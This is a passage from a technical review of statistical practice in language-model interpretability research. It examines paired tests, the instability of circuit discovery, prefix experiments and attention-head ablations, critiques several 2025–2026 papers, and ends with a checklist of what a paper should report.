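For Llama-3.2 on the first task, the attributions look excellent under one method of altering the text and worse than random under the other, a gap of 44 points. The order reverses on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review damages the text so badly. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and switching methods moved 5 of 28 comparisons across that threshold. They recommend reporting both methods and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the attributions. This seems right, since neither kind of altered text resembles the models' usual input.

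Comparing against random sets also exposes failures that can't be seen from a raw score. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, the chosen tokens did worse than random ones under deletion. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradient-based attributions, which tended to favour words like "a" at the start of a sentence. However, half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so those cases are more accurately described as no better than random.

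For paired tests, the dependence on text length is the most worrying result. An attribution method could be accurate on short original sentences but less accurate on longer modified ones. The paired difference would then partly measure this change in accuracy, even if the model used the words in the same way. Calculating win rates separately for the original and modified examples helps check for this problem. If the rates differ a lot, the attributions in the two versions are not comparable.

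### Changing the analysis settings

Every attribution depends on choices such as the method, the baseline input and the way of combining scores. Researchers have studied the effects of these choices most closely for circuits, which are small parts of a network that nearly reproduce the whole network's behaviour on some task. To find a circuit, researchers typically score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace the signal it carries with the signal from an altered input. They then average the scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring connections.

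Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for instability at each step. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was about half the mean. For a popular gradient-based approximation, it was often larger than the mean. They then resampled the inputs 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits (the number of shared connections divided by the number in either) was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8.

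Changing the settings had a larger effect. In a small Llama model, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.086 on one task and 0.071 on another. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the circuits had only 3 to 33 connections and a few borderline connections could change the overlap a great deal. On the task with the 0.071 overlap, every circuit also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and circuits that don't work would be expected to have little in common.

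Variation between inputs is less of a problem for a paired test because the test averages over inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 5% of the mean. Circuits are fragile largely because they depend on a cutoff, so a tiny change in score can add or remove a connection. A paired study that compares the top ten heads before and after an edit has the same problem, which it can avoid by comparing average attributions instead.

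In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared two versions of a model that seemed to share most of their ten highest-scoring heads. Many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. A fixed rule, such as taking the lower-numbered head, can pick the same heads in both models even though other heads scored equally well.

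In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how such choices affect the conclusions, asking whether two competent analysts documenting the same system under the EU's AI Act would give the same account of it. Mahale pre-registered a grid of settings for finding the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. The grid varied seven choices, including how to disrupt connections and which metric to use for judging circuits, and took every option from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

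A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. Two combinations of settings gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41%) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Agreeing on the evaluation metric would reduce disagreement to 59.4%, while agreeing on any one of the other six choices would leave it above 70%.

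Much of the disagreement is about circuit size, which depends on the rule for cutting off the list of connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the claims, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. This is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would contradict each other about where the behaviour is, though very large circuits lower it. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same claim because they included so much of the network. The method does find something beyond chance, since the full claims differed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, against 42% for random circuits.

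### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections, which looks like evidence of separate mechanisms.

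The circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found only with rare words also improved performance on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits.

To show that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in six networks where direct interventions confirmed that the two rules used different components. They could still have missed an advantage of less than one to three percentage points in accuracy, or a difference between features within a component.

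Mahale argues that the same explanation can't account for the disagreements in the grid. If two circuits did the same thing, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits from the grid agreed on 60.3% of examples, but given how often each was right, chance alone would produce about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.015.

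This answer is only partly convincing. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, so many had failed to capture the behaviour. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed with each other on 92% of examples. For those circuits, a low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different examples. This could happen if both circuits contained the same mechanism but lacked different minor connections.

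The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, with settings chosen to keep the circuits accurate, whereas Mahale combined many methods and kept circuits whether or not they worked. Different connections are therefore poor evidence of a different computation, and finding a circuit does little to show that it captures the behaviour. For an edit such as changing a sentence to the passive, a better test is to compare how well a circuit found on the original examples works on the edited examples and on new unedited ones.

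### Why settings can't be pooled into a p-value

Suppose a researcher measures the effect of the passive with 20 combinations of settings, and the average difference is positive in 18 of them. A sign test, which assumes the 20 results are independent, would give p = 0.0004. But all 20 come from the same model and sentences, so they tend to rise and fall together.

The settings are also not a random sample from any population. The researcher chose them, and could make the result look stronger by adding ten slight variations on a setting that gave a positive difference. Mahale therefore calculates no p-values across the grid. Even the percentages depend on what the grid contains. One of the four evaluation metrics produced 52% of the circuits, because the rule for choosing circuit size rejected most of the results from the other three. Across all circuit sizes, 48% of the claims point mainly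 to the early layers, but this does not mean there is a 48% probability that the early layers are responsible.

A single test can cover all the settings if the sentences remain the unit of analysis. If the differences are all in the same units, the researcher can average the 20 differences for each sentence and run one t-test on the averages. Otherwise, the researcher can run a sign-flip test on the median t statistic across the settings. In each shuffle, all 20 differences for a sentence must change sign together. Both tests assess whether the typical result for these settings would hold in new sentences. If the sentences come from templates, the researcher has to average or flip signs by template.

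An overall test can hide the most important result, which is that the methods disagree. If the verb's share falls under every gradient-based method and rises under every method that removes words, the average change may be close to zero, and the conclusion depends on which method better reflects the model. A report is more informative if it gives the result for the settings chosen in advance, then the size and direction of the effect under each alternative.

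## Judging a published result

Papers seldom report every figure needed to judge a corrected paired test, but readers can often work out the missing ones. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2026) is a good paper to practise on because it measures several metrics on the same prompts with and without an added prefix.

### Routing prefixes

Some AI systems use a router, which sends each request to the model, or part of a model, that suits it best. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test the belief that routing makes a model's activations sparser (concentrated in fewer components) and its output more certain. Instead of studying a real router, they put a short prefix before each prompt. There were five conditions:

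- no prefix
- a correct tag, such as "RouteTag=math" before a maths problem
- a wrong tag, such as "RouteTag=code" before a maths problem
- a placebo tag, with a meaningless string of similar length in place of the subject
- an expert instruction, such as "You are a Math Expert. Please solve the problem step by step."

They ran three open models on prompts about maths, output formats and common sense. To measure sparsity, they used the Hoyer formula. For an activation vector h with d components, it is

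(√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖h‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The result is 0 if all components are the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. A long vector of normally distributed random numbers scores about 0.2.

The second metric is the share of last-layer attention that goes to keywords for the subject, such as "equation" for maths. The third, output stability, is measured by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and by how much five sampled answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

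The table gives average changes relative to no prefix. The attention figures are for the last token of the prompt.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, early layers, correct tag | −0.015 | −0.016 | −0.005 |
| Sparsity, early layers, expert instruction | −0.016 | −0.017 | −0.003 |
| Sparsity, middle layers, correct tag | −0.014 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| Sparsity, middle layers, expert instruction | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
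| Keyword attention, correct tag | −0.039 | +0.015 | −0.041 |
| Keyword attention, expert instruction | −0.037 | +0.016 | −0.040 |

Sparsity therefore fell in early and middle layers, contrary to the belief. Zhang and colleagues also report that the placebo tag had almost no effect on sparsity.

### Recovering the statistics

The methods section mentions paired t-tests or Wilcoxon tests with BH correction. An appendix specifies t-tests for keyword attention, corrected within each table of six results, but omits the test statistics and adjusted p-values to save space. For sparsity, Zhang and colleagues don't say which test they used, how many tests were in the family or what FDR level they chose.

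These omissions matter less than they otherwise would, because the tables give a standard error for every average. Dividing each average by its standard error gives absolute t statistics above 12 for all 12 attention results, including those for the first generated token, so all 12 would remain significant after any correction.

The number of pairs is harder to establish, because the appendix describes about 200 prompts for each of three subjects, while the main text gives a range of hundreds to a thousand per subject. A table of correlations helps, because the p-value of a correlation r depends only on r and the number of observations, n. In Llama, the correlation between changes in keyword attention and changes in entropy was 0.117, with a p-value of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which requires about 3,000 observations. The figures for the other two models imply the same number.

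That could mean 1,000 prompts per subject, or 600 prompts counted once for each of the five sampled answers, which would be pseudoreplication. If the five rows for a prompt were identical, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of √5. With that corrected, the attention results would still be significant, with t statistics above 5. But Mistral's correlation of −0.072, which Zhang and colleagues call significant, would have a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.00008.

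Some of the conclusions also don't match the tables. Zhang and colleagues conclude that falling sparsity goes with falling entropy only in Qwen, and that the correlations are near zero in the other models. But for the expert instruction, the correlations are 0.31 in Qwen, 0.19 in Mistral and 0.14 in Llama, all marked as highly significant. When they replaced entropy with differences in meaning, Mistral had the strongest correlation (0.14) and Qwen's was only 0.02. All of these correlations are weak, since even 0.31 accounts for less than 10% of the variance, but Qwen differs from the other models much less clearly than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

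They also describe the changes in late layers as much smaller or near zero. In Mistral, however, the correct tag lowered sparsity by 0.016 in the first third of the layers, 0.012 in the second, and only 0.002 overall. If the overall figure weights all layers equally, sparsity must have risen by about 0.02 in the last third, more than it fell in either of the other two thirds.

### Which part of the prefix mattered

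The design has better controls than most. The placebo tag serves as the harmless edit that Yang and colleagues recommend, and the wrong tag could show whether the model responds to the right subject or to any subject. But none of the tables contains a result for either tag. The useful tests would compare the correct tag with the placebo and with the wrong tag within each prompt. Without them, the study can't show that naming the right subject had any effect.

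The placebo result, even without a figure, is some evidence that the tag's length and format don't explain the drop in sparsity. It is weaker evidence about the expert instructions, which are longer and written as ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues average sparsity over the prompt's tokens and don't mention leaving out the prefix. Suppose sparsity averages 0.40 over a 100-token prompt and 0.26 over a 12-token instruction (both averages are invented). The combined average is 0.385, a drop of 0.015, even if the activations for the original 100 tokens don't change. Averaging over only the tokens that both versions share would rule this out.

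Keyword attention has a similar problem, because a prefix that attracts any attention leaves less for the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues interpret the drops in Llama and Qwen as "cognitive offloading", meaning that the model relies on the prefix instead of the keywords. A meaningless prefix might cause the same drop, but they report no attention results for a placebo prefix.

The instruction for common-sense questions includes the phrase "choose the most plausible option", and "choose", "most" and "option" are all on the keyword list for that subject. If the metric counts them, the instruction raises keyword attention just by adding keywords. This can't fully explain the rise in Mistral, where the correct tag had almost the same effect without containing those words.

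The study therefore shows that these prefixes shifted both metrics on average in the prompts tested, and probably in similar prompts. It gives good reason to doubt that a routing prefix makes activations sparser throughout a model. A claim about expert instructions in general would require tests with more wordings, since the main experiments used one fixed template per subject. Zhang and colleagues note that a text prefix is only a stand-in for a real router. They did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the lower sparsity affects the output.

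### Changing the attribution method instead of the input

A paired test can also compare two attribution methods on the same input. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, trained a language model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from text generated from patients' clinical data. They calculated attributions with and without a sparse autoencoder and compared the two sets on sparseness and two stability scores. The stability scores measure how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly, relative to the change in the input or the output, so lower scores are better.

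Both members of each pair use the same text and the same classifier, so a significant difference is a finding about the attribution method and can't show that the model processes anything differently. A comparison with an autoencoder with random weights, the equivalent of a harmless edit, would show whether any improvement comes from the trained autoencoder's learned features.

In the task with two groups, healthy people and Alzheimer's patients, adding the autoencoder gave p < 10⁻⁵⁵ for integrated gradients and p < 10⁻⁹⁵ for TEO, a network that Mamalakis and colleagues trained to combine several attribution methods. If the pairs are independent, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a tiny p-value doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, since p = 10⁻⁵⁰ could come from 100 pairs with a d_z of about 3 or from 10,000 pairs with a d_z of 0.15.

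The averages are more informative. For the Alzheimer's group, TEO's input-stability score fell from 5.05 to 1.62, a large change given standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.17. But for integrated gradients, Mamalakis and colleagues say the stability scores were nearly the same with and without the autoencoder. The p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵ must therefore reflect either a very small change in stability or a change in some other metric.

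Even the large improvement for TEO needs careful interpretation, because TEO's training objective includes sparseness and both stability scores. The comparison is fair because both versions had the same objective, but better scores show mainly that one version met that objective more fully. High stability alone does not make an explanation useful, since an explanation that was identical for every patient would be perfectly stable. Editing a decisive test result in a patient's text would show whether the stable attributions still change when they should.

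The direction of the effects also needs checking. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder increased sparseness in the two-group task. But in their table, TEO's sparseness fell from 0.42 to 0.27 in both groups, and the sparseness of another gradient-based method fell from 0.33 to 0.20 in one group and from 0.25 to 0.17 in the other. A two-sided p-value is equally small for an increase and a decrease, so it can't reveal this mismatch.

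The result with 17 degrees of freedom has a larger p-value but is easier to evaluate. It comes from a task with three groups and concerns output stability for people with mild cognitive impairment. The paired t-test gave t(17) = −10.12, so there were 18 pairs and d_z was 10.12/√18, or about 2.4. The Wilcoxon statistic was 0, so all 18 differences had the same sign. Its p-value of 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ is close to the minimum for this test with 18 pairs, which is 2/2¹⁸, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The adjusted p-value is three times as large, which suggests a family of only three tests, probably one for each metric.

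The other two metrics were significant in the Wilcoxon test, with rank sums of 19 and 17 and p-values of 0.00117 and 0.00079. These are the exact p-values for a two-sided test with 19 pairs or a one-sided test with 18, so either the number of pairs or the direction of the test seems to have varied. Doubling the p-values would not change the conclusion. The t-test for sparseness was not significant, and Mamalakis and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this.

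They also disclose that they could not run matched tests on the other two groups because the pairs were incomplete. The finding for the three-group task therefore rests on one group. Readers also need to know why pairs were missing, since the remaining pairs may be unrepresentative if the method tended to fail on certain patients.

The main text does not make clear whether the 18 pairs are patients. If they were attribution methods instead, it would be unclear which population the p-value applies to. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) handles this problem well. It reports paired p-values for an image classifier across seven attribution methods but labels them descriptive, because the methods are neither independent samples nor repeated runs.

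### From significant heads to important ones

Two studies of attention heads followed their corrected tests with interventions. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,582 pairs of English sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper because "he" or "she" helped clean the room. An Italian translation has to give the housekeeper a grammatical gender, and the pronoun determines which is correct.

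Manna and colleagues measured each head's attention to the pronoun while the model generated the gendered words. Their significance tests compared general language models with versions trained for translation, not "he" with "she". They ran a paired Wilcoxon test for each head and applied the BH procedure. Attention rose significantly in 17.3% to 49.7% of heads, depending on the model and language.

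So many heads were significant that significance alone is a poor way to shortlist them. To find out which heads contribute to the translation, Manna and colleagues ranked them by their attention to the pronoun and switched off the highest-ranked ones. In the translation model TowerInstruct, switching off just 4 of 1,024 heads changed the preferred Italian article from feminine to masculine in 74.3% of the sentences that needed a feminine one. Only 9.5% of the masculine articles changed. Switching off up to 20 random heads had little effect.

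This is much stronger evidence than the significance tests, but it has limits. Manna and colleagues kept only the pairs that each model had translated correctly, which left 358 for TowerInstruct and 673 for another model, TowerPlus. The two models' results (74.3% and 27.2% of feminine articles changed) therefore come from different sets of sentences. When the pronoun was neutral, TowerInstruct chose the masculine 76% of the time in Italian, so losing information about either pronoun should push it towards the masculine. The asymmetry between feminine and masculine therefore doesn't show that the heads respond mainly to "she". Manna and colleagues also describe the heads as helping to override a masculine default.

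Their random heads could come from any layer. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used a stricter control, comparing each head they disabled with others in the same layer. They studied how small Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each head, a one-sided paired t-test compared the attention from "lamb" to the adjective with the head's usual attention to the preceding word. This baseline is sensible because a head that always attends to the preceding word would otherwise seem to specialise in adjectives. The FDR correction covered every head at every saved stage of training. For the smallest model, that would be 3,696 tests (24 heads × 154 stages).

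At the end of training, only one head in layer 3 of that model was still significant. Rivière and Trott then edited the phrases, for example to "friendly sort of lamb". The significant head now attended mostly to "of", while a neighbouring head that was no longer significant still attended to "friendly". The significant head was therefore the wrong choice for anyone looking for a head that tracks the adjective. Rivière and Trott did not use a significance test to compare the original and edited phrases, but the edit was still more informative than the p-values.

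When Rivière and Trott disabled the two heads, the model became worse at predicting how closely people think two uses of a word are related. The share of variance explained, about 0.15 in the intact model, fell by 0.03 more than when they disabled the control heads. In a larger model, the extra loss averaged only 0.001 across layers (p = 0.001), and they found none in the layer that predicted the ratings best. That p-value treats stages of the same training run as independent observations, and a loss this small would hardly matter even if it were certain.

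### What a paper should report

Reporting the family of tests takes little space. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity, lists 153 tests, of which 58 were descriptive and 95 had p-values. After BH correction, 63 of the 95 were significant, and the paper identifies its main null results. If the 95 tests formed one family, these counts give a p-value cutoff of about 63 × 0.05/95, or 0.033.

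| Item | Why it matters | What its absence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs and unit of analysis | They determine the standard error | Whether repeated measurements inflated the sample |
| Full text of the edits, with token counts | Edits have side effects | Whether length or wording explains the change |
| Exact metric, including which tokens count and which output it explains | Added tokens can shift an average or a share | Whether the metric was bound to move |
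| Average change with its confidence interval, and how many pairs moved each way | A p-value mixes effect size with sample size | Whether the change is large or typical |
| Which test, one- or two-sided, and when the authors chose it | Tests have different null hypotheses | Whether the authors picked the most favourable result |
| Every test in the family, with raw and adjusted p-values | The BH cutoff depends on all of them | Whether the correction covered the right tests |
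| Direct comparison with a harmless edit | Almost any edit can move a metric | Whether the intended property caused the change |
| Missing and excluded pairs, with reasons | Exclusions can depend on the outcome | Which inputs the result describes |
| Results under other attribution settings | Methods often disagree | Whether the finding depends on one method |
| Intervention with matched controls | Attributions can misidentify what a model uses | Whether the component affects the output |
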